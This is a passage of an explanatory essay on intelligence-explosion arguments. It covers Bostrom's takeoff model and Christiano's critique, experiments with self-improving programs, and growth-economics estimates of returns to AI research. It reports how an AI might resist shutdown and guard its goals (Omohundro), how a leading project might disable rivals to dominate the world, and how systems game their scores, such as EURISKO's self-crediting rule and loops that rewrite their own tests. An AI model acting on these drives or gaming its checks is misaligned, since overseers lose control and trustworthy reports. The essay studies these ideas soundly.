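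In Bostrom's defence, his examples only had to show that a sharp drop in recalcitrance was possible, and he admitted that nobody knew the shape of the curve. His hardware argument also doesn't depend on analogy alone, because people can copy software. Chan and colleagues calculated that one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which is an example of what Bostrom called a hardware overhang. Grace's objection is weaker here, because a developer that needs a huge stock of chips for training can later use them to run copies.

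### What the equation measures

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objected that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* traces this problem to how little Bostrom wrote about what intelligence is. Without units, recalcitrance can take whatever value makes the equation balance. Recalcitrance also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, a difficulty Chalmers had conceded for his own argument. A process with constant recalcitrance on one scale has rising recalcitrance on a logarithmic one.

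The length of a takeoff doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a system can do one researcher's work in March and a whole field's work in September, the change took six months on any scale. A modeller can therefore replace "intelligence" with something measurable, such as the computing power that a fixed task requires, and then estimate how much research each improvement takes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes roughly this approach, using a simple economic model of technological progress. Others can then use Bostrom's relation as a template and fill it in with data. Benthall also found the relation useful for making intuitions explicit.

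Benthall's other criticisms are less successful. He wrote that Bostrom ignored the possibility of rising recalcitrance, but Bostrom allows for it in the book and argues that a fast takeoff could still occur if optimisation power grew quickly enough. Benthall also tried to show that recalcitrance must be high for prediction, a skill that any intelligent system needs. A predictor's calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows. It also can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence, which it has to collect from the world. All this is true, but he gave no estimate of how far an AI would start from the limits on accuracy and speed. His point about evidence is the most useful, because a system that needs new experiments can't get them by rewriting its own code.

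### From a fast takeoff to world domination

Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". He compared the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rivals to see whether one project could gain such a lead. In six technology races of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, the runner-up trailed by between one and 60 months. A takeoff lasting days would therefore end before the next project began its own, but several projects would probably go through a slow takeoff at the same time.

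The outcome of a moderate takeoff depends on the crossover. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. The leader could use those months to disable its competitors and form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

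Bostrom's own data give a reason for doubt, since the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months and did not come to rule the world. In the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, some readers thought it could have done so by attacking immediately. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany. The comparison is loose because a superintelligence might lead in many technologies at once, but it shows that a long lead in one weapon that looks decisive may not be enough to dominate the world.

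The size of the project also matters. By one estimate in the same discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented that a thousandfold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

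### Christiano's alternative

In February 2018 Christiano explained on his blog why he expected a slow takeoff. He thought that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built the strongest kind, which would therefore arrive in a world already changing very fast. He did not mean that AI would matter less or later. He argued that an inferior version of something is easier to build, and that an inferior version of general AI would have almost as large an effect. In his view, this reasoning had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

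Christiano applied the same idea to self-improvement, expecting an AI that improves itself slowly to come before one that improves itself quickly. He thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had cited in 2008. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will select AI systems for usefulness at every stage.

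Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. If annual growth went 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and then 100%, the takeoff would be slow, because output multiplies by 2.6 in the first four years. If growth went 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and then 100%, it would be fast.

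The test is clear, but it measures the economy instead of the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides output into a part driven by AI and the rest. AI can improve gradually for years while its part is too small to affect the total. Suppose the rest of the economy grows 3% a year and the AI part starts tiny. If the AI part triples every year, world output completes a four-year doubling about ten weeks before its first one-year doubling begins, which barely counts as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI grows smoothly in both cases.

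Slow adoption could have the same effect, because laws, habits and construction can hold back output even when capable systems exist. An AI system might also gain decisive power before output figures change at all. Slumps also complicate the test. Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for a doubling that was not preceded by another doubling that took four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 almost qualified, but output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

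As of December 2026, world output has not come close to doubling in four years, so the test is still unresolved. Events so far favour Christiano's view, since weaker AI came first and companies already pay for it, but the final stage could still be very rapid.

The evidence gives less support to Christiano's choice of world output as the measure. Anthropic reported a jump in automated research between March and August 2026, while the world economy went on growing by a few percent a year. If AI research can change that much in five months without a visible effect on world output, a one-year doubling of output could come before a four-year one even if AI itself had developed step by step, as Christiano expected.

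### The book's influence and Bostrom's later views

*Superintelligence* began as a chapter of a planned book on catastrophic risks. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that it became a *New York Times* best-seller in 2014, which was unusual for such a dense book. Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) says that Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised Bostrom's book, and that Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Musk then gave the first major funding for technical AI safety work. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

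Ough also credits Bostrom's institute with some of the earliest experimental work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano and Jan Leike both spent time there and later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers now use the method for all the major language models. The institute closed in April 2024, after what it described as growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

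It is hard to say how much of the change in opinion the book caused, because neural networks were improving rapidly in the same years and would have drawn attention to the subject anyway. But Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), which rejects the prediction of catastrophe, still credits the book more than any other with moving concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious".

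Bostrom's later work gives much more weight to the harm of waiting. He ends the book by calling the reduction of existential risk the main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Suppose somebody has 40 years left, and would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Even with a 95% chance of immediate death, developing it would raise their expected remaining life from 40 years to 50. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

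The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, whose possible loss was a central concern of the book. Bostrom acknowledges this in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says he set the impersonal question aside for later work that he may never do. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* changes whose interests Bostrom counts, but it gives no reason to think a takeoff would be slower or safer than he argued in 2014.

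## Research on programs that improve themselves

Bostrom had to guess how hard it would be for a machine to improve itself, because there were hardly any self-improving machines to study. Researchers had been trying to build one since the 1970s, but for decades they produced little more than one striking program and one theorem. Since 2025 they have published hundreds of papers, a few of which directly test whether a program has become better at improving programs.

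### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO grew out of AM (1976), his earlier program for finding interesting ideas in mathematics. AM started with elementary ideas about sets and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to try next. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but then stopped finding interesting ideas. Lenat thought that rules written for sets worked poorly for numbers, and AM had no way to write new ones.

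EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, with entries for when a heuristic applied, what it did and how much it was worth. One kind of heuristic made a more specialised version of anything that was occasionally useful but usually a waste of time. It could work on other heuristics, and even on itself.

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame with very long rules in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget. The program simulated battles between possible fleets, and Lenat won the 1981 national tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982.

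Lenat did much of the work himself. In *EURISKO* (1983), he describes running the program overnight, then discarding its bad ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Nobody ran the program without him, so the tournaments show what Lenat and the program could do together.

Lenat also had to watch for rules that gamed the scoring. One rule that EURISKO wrote soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

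Lenat and John Seely Brown explained much of the stall in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM made small changes to short programs that defined mathematical concepts in the language Lisp. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics required much longer programs, and small changes to those mostly produced nonsense. Lenat had to design a new notation that made heuristics short before EURISKO could make progress on them. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, improvements set off further improvements only while a person kept the notation suited to the subject. Lenat concluded that his programs knew too little about the world, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc.

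### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that would not need anyone to throw out its bad ideas, because it would change itself only after proving that the change was worth making. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with ordinary code for acting in its environment, and with a second part that searches for proofs.
2. It holds a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its environment, the rewards it should collect, and its own initial code, including the proof searcher.
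3. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that running the rewrite now yields more expected reward, over the rest of the machine's life, than leaving the code alone and searching on.
4. As soon as it finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, even the proof searcher.

Suppose a machine earns 10 units of reward a day and has 100 days left. It finds a rewrite that would earn 11 a day, or 1,100 in total, but end the search for further rewrites. If its axioms imply that 20 more days of searching would turn up a rewrite earning 12 a day, waiting would earn 20 × 10 + 80 × 12 = 1,160. The machine can't prove that it should switch, so it waits. If the first rewrite left the search running, switching would earn 20 × 11 + 80 × 12 = 1,180, and the machine would adopt it at once.

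Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this comparison. If the axioms are true and consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is better, in expectation, than continuing to search for another. The machine therefore won't accept a small gain that blocks a larger one it could have expected. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the same test applies to every level of self-improvement. A change to the proof searcher has to pass the same comparison as a change to the code for acting, so the design needs no separate program to improve the searcher.

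The theorem doesn't guarantee that a Gödel machine will ever find a rewrite. It holds even if the machine never proves anything useful, however long it searches, and so never changes. The benefit of some rewrites may also be impossible to prove, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the machine would have to ignore those rewrites.

Search time is a worse problem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every possible proof-writing program, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the computing time. A 50-bit program, about as long as six letters of text, gets one part in 2^50. If that program needs one second of computing to write out the proof, the search takes about 36 million years, and every further bit doubles that time. Designers can shorten the search by supplying good proof methods, but then more of the machine's intelligence comes from the designers.

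Most changes that people care about may be impossible to prove beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how developers trained the underlying model, and no practical set of axioms is enough to prove which will happen.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes another difficulty. A cautious machine would replace its proof searcher only after proving that whatever the new searcher proves is true. Theorems of Gödel and Löb imply that a consistent system can't prove this about a searcher that uses the same axioms.

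### What a self-improving system would want

A Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite by its current measure of reward, so it would normally reject a rewrite that changed that measure. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that the same is true of a much wider range of systems.

Omohundro's argument starts from economics. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will spend resources switching between them and end up where it began. If it can redesign itself, it has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and it comes to act as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. He argues that some behaviours would serve almost any such function. The system will protect its utility function from change, since a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones.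 It will also try to avoid being switched off, to acquire resources, and to improve itself further. His example is a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged because it could no longer win games.

Omohundro also discusses EURISKO's credit-stealing rule. He expected a system to guard itself against such rules if it understood the difference between a high score and what the score was supposed to measure. But a system that values the score itself has no reason to guard against them.

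Rohin Shah made a more general objection in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018). A robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function, one that assigns the highest value to exactly that sequence of twitches, and it has no use for money or computers. Consistency alone therefore doesn't lead to the drives on Omohundro's list. His argument also has to assume that the system cares about the state of the world over a long period. That is quite plausible for AI systems, since developers do train them to finish long projects, but whether it holds depends on the training and has to be checked, because economic theory can't establish it.

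### Testing instead of proof

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a version of Schmidhuber's idea became feasible only with agents built on large language models. These agents also improve themselves in a loop, but they test changes by experiment instead of proving that they will help.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the code that supplies prompts, tools and instructions for what to do next. The agent reads logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its harness. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and stores it in an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks another agent from the archive, favouring those that have high scores and have produced few new versions. The language model and the rules for keeping and choosing agents never change.

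After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20.0% at the start. It had better editing tools, and it made several attempts and picked the best. The new harness also worked with a newer model that was not used in the run, raising its score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

Results on the other benchmark, Polyglot, show that such scores can overstate improvement, because a search that picks the best of many noisy scores partly selects for luck. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller.

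Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs other than itself. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of candidate programs for a problem. A language model produces variations on the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The evaluator and the model stay fixed during the search.

One problem was to speed up a piece of code used to train Gemini, the company's family of language models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the code ran 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%, so the code had taken only about 5% of the total. A three-month training run would finish about a day sooner. Since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, this is a feedback loop of the kind Good described, but a very weak one. Google DeepMind also said that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise such code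 from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which probably matters more for the speed of research than the day saved.

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, applies the method to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on problems such as training a model to reach a target. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data that the research agent never sees. The language models, the spending limit for each task, the outer agent and the acceptance rule stayed fixed during the main run.

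In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Some of the seven acceptances may be due to noise. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that a loop like this one would accept 4.2 of 99 proposals on average even if all were exactly as good as the original and only noise separated their scores. Two repeat runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

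The better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, and it matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four too. Progress was uneven, though, and the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them.

The run also reduced cheating, although nobody had selected for that. On a separate set of tasks, writing fast code for graphics chips, the starting agent's test gains failed to carry over to real use in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the final agent. One of the scoring scripts crashed whenever a single test failed, and the loop repaired the script instead of exploiting the flaw. This was a better outcome than Lenat had with his credit-stealing rule, perhaps because the research agents never saw the score used to select them.

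### Better agents and better improvers

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets out a four-level scale of evidence for distinguishing gains at a task from what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement. At the first level, a system adapts to its current task. At the second, it keeps what it has learned. At the third, it revises its own method of learning and passes the revision on. The fourth level requires verification that the revised method produces larger gains. An intelligence explosion requires repeated self-improvement at the fourth level.

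Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made all the changes. Its progress soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the later agents were better at modifying agents, but they were also working on different code from the original agent. The argument relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks will be better at rewriting itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* reports that Wang and colleagues, who built the related Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do.

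Chen, Zhu and Zheng explain why an improver's results depend so much on the system it starts with. Suppose any improver adds 0.1 to system A and 0.8 to system B, because B is easier to improve. If an early improver worked on A and a later one on B, the later one would look eight times as good, though the two are equally able. A better improver can also look worse if it starts with a system that has little room left to improve. The solution is a swap test, in which the old and new improvers each start from the same system with the same budget.

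Srikanth and colleagues, who developed AIDE², ran what they called an ignition test. They moved the step-47 agent into the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent in that role, with both starting from the same research agent. Over three runs each, the final scores averaged 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The step-47 agent seemed to reach its score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but they considered three runs too few to tell, and more would have cost too much.

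Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a positive result in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system, MetaRSI-v1, improves a fairly small open language model by generating training data, editing the model's harness and adjusting its weights. A scheduling policy decides the order of these operations, and the policies for making changes can themselves change. The system cannot change the final tests or the rule for releasing a new version. A single round raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points, compared with 7.3 when people fixed the order of the same operations.

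After the first round, the system revised its scheduling policy. Tan and colleagues then ran the second round twice from the same system with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2, or 47% more. Over five rounds, the totals were 20.7 and 26.2 points.

This is the clearest demonstration so far of a program getting better at improving itself, but its gains still shrank. The original improver's gains fell to 1.5 points or less in the fourth round and the revised improver's in the fifth, so the revision delayed the slowdown by only one round. The slowdown may be partly due to the benchmarks, which leave less room for improvement as scores rise. The comparison also excludes the cost of revising the improver, which Tan and colleagues count separately.

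| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Measured gain | Did the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own harness | Language model, archive and selection rules | SWE-bench 20.0% to 50.0% | Suggestive, but no swap test |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a given problem | Language model and evaluator | Gemini training 1% shorter | Not tested |
| AIDE² | A research agent's harness | Language models, outer agent and acceptance rule | Score 0.703 to 0.778 | Inconclusive |
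| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, harness, weights and policies | Final tests and release rule | 10.9 points on average | Yes, 7.2 points against 4.9 in one round |

Swap tests, which compare an earlier and a later improver from the same start on equal budgets, are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver and 23 of the 26 included some relevant comparison, but only four ran a swap test. Three of the four favoured the later improver and one had mixed results. Most of the 90 studies also ran the loop only once or didn't report the number of runs. An AI assistant read the studies first and judged them rather generously, but a person independently checked all the comparisons of improvers.

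STOP, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, is a program that improves code and is then applied to its own code. Its ability to improve other programs rose over a few rounds when it used GPT-4, but fell when it used weaker models. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a threshold for self-improvement, though on a very small scale.

Researchers have shown repeatedly that a system can get better at its tasks over many generations, but the evidence that the improver itself gets better mostly covers a single step. Besides STOP, the audit lists one study that compared improvers from three successive rounds and another that compared five, with the improvers in each study starting from the same point. Both studies favoured the later improvers, but neither confirmed that the budgets were equal. To show that self-improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many generations and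 find that the later improvers' advantage grows. MetaRSI-v1's total lead did grow over five rounds, but only the second round compared the two improvers starting from the same system.

### The need for a judge

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them studied improvement against an outside standard that the system couldn't change. It also found that self-improvement works best where the standard is strictest, as with a proof checker or a set of software tests, and worst where a model judges its own work.

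Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. In 53 of the loops, the answers could be checked with software, a simulation or a published result. Economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy had almost no loops, although language models have about as much knowledge of those subjects as of the ones where the loops work.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 14 of the 90 studies they reviewed involved systems that rewrite their own tests, eight of them without any fixed outside reference. In such a system, a score may rise only because the test has become easier, much as EURISKO's rule raised its own worth rating without discovering anything.

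Programs can check only some of the work in AI research. They can measure whether a change makes training faster, and both AlphaEvolve and AIDE² use such measurements. Chen, Wang and Qu think people remain involved mainly to set the direction of research. They argue that better checkers could take over part of that job but couldn't decide which problems are worth testing.

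## Economic models and estimates of the returns to AI research

An experiment on a self-improving program can show whether one system has become better at improving another, but not whether AI research as a whole would speed up. That also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder and on what research needs besides intelligence. Economists had already built models of both to explain economic growth. Over the past decade they have applied these models to AI and tried to measure the feedback Good described.

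### Population, ideas and machines

In most modern growth theory, people discover ideas that make everyone more productive. An idea can serve any number of people at once, so a larger population can benefit from more discoveries. Michael Kremer (1993) studied the last million years and found that growth had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. Ord recounts that Kremer's equations produced a finite-time singularity. More food supported more people, who found more ideas, which led to more food. The loop weakened once richer families stopped having more children.

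AI could restore the feedback loop between output and labour, because a company can use income to buy chips and run more AI workers on them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard models of research-driven growth generally produce explosive growth if people can increase the labour supply by reinvesting output.

In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that can replicate themselves from machines that can improve themselves. If machines take over all of production, including the building of more machines, growth rises dramatically. Automating research speeds up this transformation but may not be enough to cause it alone. Good emphasized the machine's ability to design, but in these models its ability to replicate itself matters at least as much.

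### The tasks that machines cannot do

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines how growth changes when AI helps to produce ideas. It shows how automation could make growth accelerate or even explode, but also how a few tasks that are hard to automate could limit it. Cunningham and colleagues count the paper among the founding works of the field.

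The strength of this brake depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, inputs work only in fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, the scarcest input eventually limits output, while above 1, a plentiful input can largely replace a scarce one.

Suppose research consists of many tasks, machines do some of them instantly and for free, and the same number of people as before concentrate on the rest. Research can then speed up by a factor of at most s^(−1/(1−σ)), where s is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ, which is below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

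| Tasks that only people can do | Greatest speed-up at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

When σ is below 1, hard-to-automate tasks therefore always impose a ceiling, but the ceiling rises as machines take over more of them. Whether these tasks prevent an explosion depends on how fast s falls, which we can't predict from theory or from the history of other industries.

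In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus searched economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity. In his model, a singularity requires computers to substitute easily for other inputs. If they did, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising. Taken together, his tests suggested that a singularity was not near.

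Nordhaus's result is better evidence about the economy than about the feedback loop in AI research. His reading of the data was sensible, but the data came from years when AI did hardly any research. The feedback could also become strong inside a few AI companies while they were still too small to affect national statistics.

### Deriving the software model

The chip figures that Thorstad used to show that ideas get harder to find come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found the same pattern in farming and drug development. The usual model of a software intelligence explosion builds this in from the start. It uses an equation that Charles Jones proposed for the whole economy in 1995:

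dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. L is research labour, and δ sets the overall speed of progress. The exponent λ, normally at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, and the exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the percentage growth rate of A by 52% instead of 100%, because some of them repeat each other's work. If A doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, its growth rate falls by 29%, because the easy ideas have already been found. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises for any β above zero.

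Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computing power C. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δC^λ is a constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with

p = 1 + λ − β

In the example, p = 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency adds researchers, which raises the growth rate by 52%, but also makes problems harder, which lowers it by 29%. The two effects multiply to a net gain of about 7%, so the next doubling takes 93% as long as the last.

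Growth accelerates if p is above 1, that is, if λ is greater than β. Most economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. In the example, r = 1.2. Ord uses r to mean p, so in his notation the same example has r = 1.1.

p and r cross 1 together, but they are not interchangeable. In the table below, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this figure, which is a recent estimate for training efficiency.

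| λ | β | r | p | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | Never |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 11 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5.6 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 years |

An estimate of r can therefore indicate whether progress would accelerate, but not how quickly. Estimating the speed also requires separate values of λ and β, which are much harder to measure.

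The argument depends heavily on the step L = CA. If A measures how efficiently a trained model runs, the step is exact, since halving the compute each automated researcher needs doubles the number that can run. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, better software gives them a more capable model rather than more copies of it. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

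The step also assumes full automation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research capacity eventually grows as fast as effective computing power or as fast as the ceiling set by human tasks rises when their share shrinks, whichever is slower. If σ = 0.5 and each doubling of A automates a tenth of the remaining tasks that only people can do, the ceiling rises by only 23% per doubling, and L grows roughly as A^0.3 instead of A. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p falls from 1.1 to about 0.68, and the model no longer produces an explosion.

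### What the estimates of r rest on

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated. If software efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, growth in research effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of the problems, and r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, for example, research effort rose eighteenfold, or 4.2 doublings, while chip power doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5.

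That number is not enough reason to expect a hardware explosion, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort in dollars, which paid for equipment as well as people. An AI that supplies only labour would raise only part of that input, and Chan and colleagues point out that r for labour alone is lower.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this approach to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), measuring research effort by the number of human researchers. They found that AI software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. They concluded that the first systems able to fully automate AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips.

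In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, included values below 1, at which progress would fade.

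A paper count misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's spending since late 2022. Each year, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They estimated that computing power accounted for about two thirds of research spending. Weighted by share of spending, their figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

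The answer depends heavily on how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. The table combines these estimates with the OpenAI figures for research effort. The last column holds computing power fixed, using an assumption explained in the next part.

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | r | r with computing power fixed |
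|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, frontier models) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The estimates come from different years and different kinds of progress, so the table is only a rough check. But it shows that the answer can change depending on which estimate of a single input is used.

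Historical estimates of r are biased in both directions. Computing power grew rapidly, and some apparent software gains depended on it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, helps much more at large scale than at small scale. With a fixed stock of chips, r would probably be lower than the historical figure. But r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out progress in later training and in the tools around a model. It would also be higher if academic research has grown more slowly than the companies' own, because total research effort would then have grown more slowly than these measures suggest.

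Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate after full automation if Ho and Whitfill's estimates held. Those estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across the three subfields, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The weak point is the estimate λ = 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. If the ratio stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months with λ = 1 and about three years with λ = 0.6. The λ = 0.6 case also needs a nearly millionfold gain in software efficiency, compared with less than 400-fold in the original calculation. Software might well reach physical or mathematical limits before improving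 that much, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more direct calibration, in which each point of AI capability raises research productivity by 9%. The feedback would reach its critical strength at 15%, so it is at roughly 60% of that strength. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

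The feedback could pass the critical level for a while and then weaken. Suppose running a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one becomes free, the total cost only halves. Some components also have little room to improve. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary growth spurts are very likely, because AI helps most where people can check results easily.

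### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for one another's experiments to finish.

Ho and Whitfill give a simple version of this objection. They assume that computing power for experiments (K) and labour (L) combine in the form K^ε L^(1−ε). If markets are competitive, ε equals the share of research spending that goes on computing power, about two thirds. When only L grows, the effective return is (1 − ε)r, or about a third of the measured r. The last column of the table above shows these adjusted returns, and all the central estimates are below 1. Even software progress of tenfold a year would not raise the return above 1.

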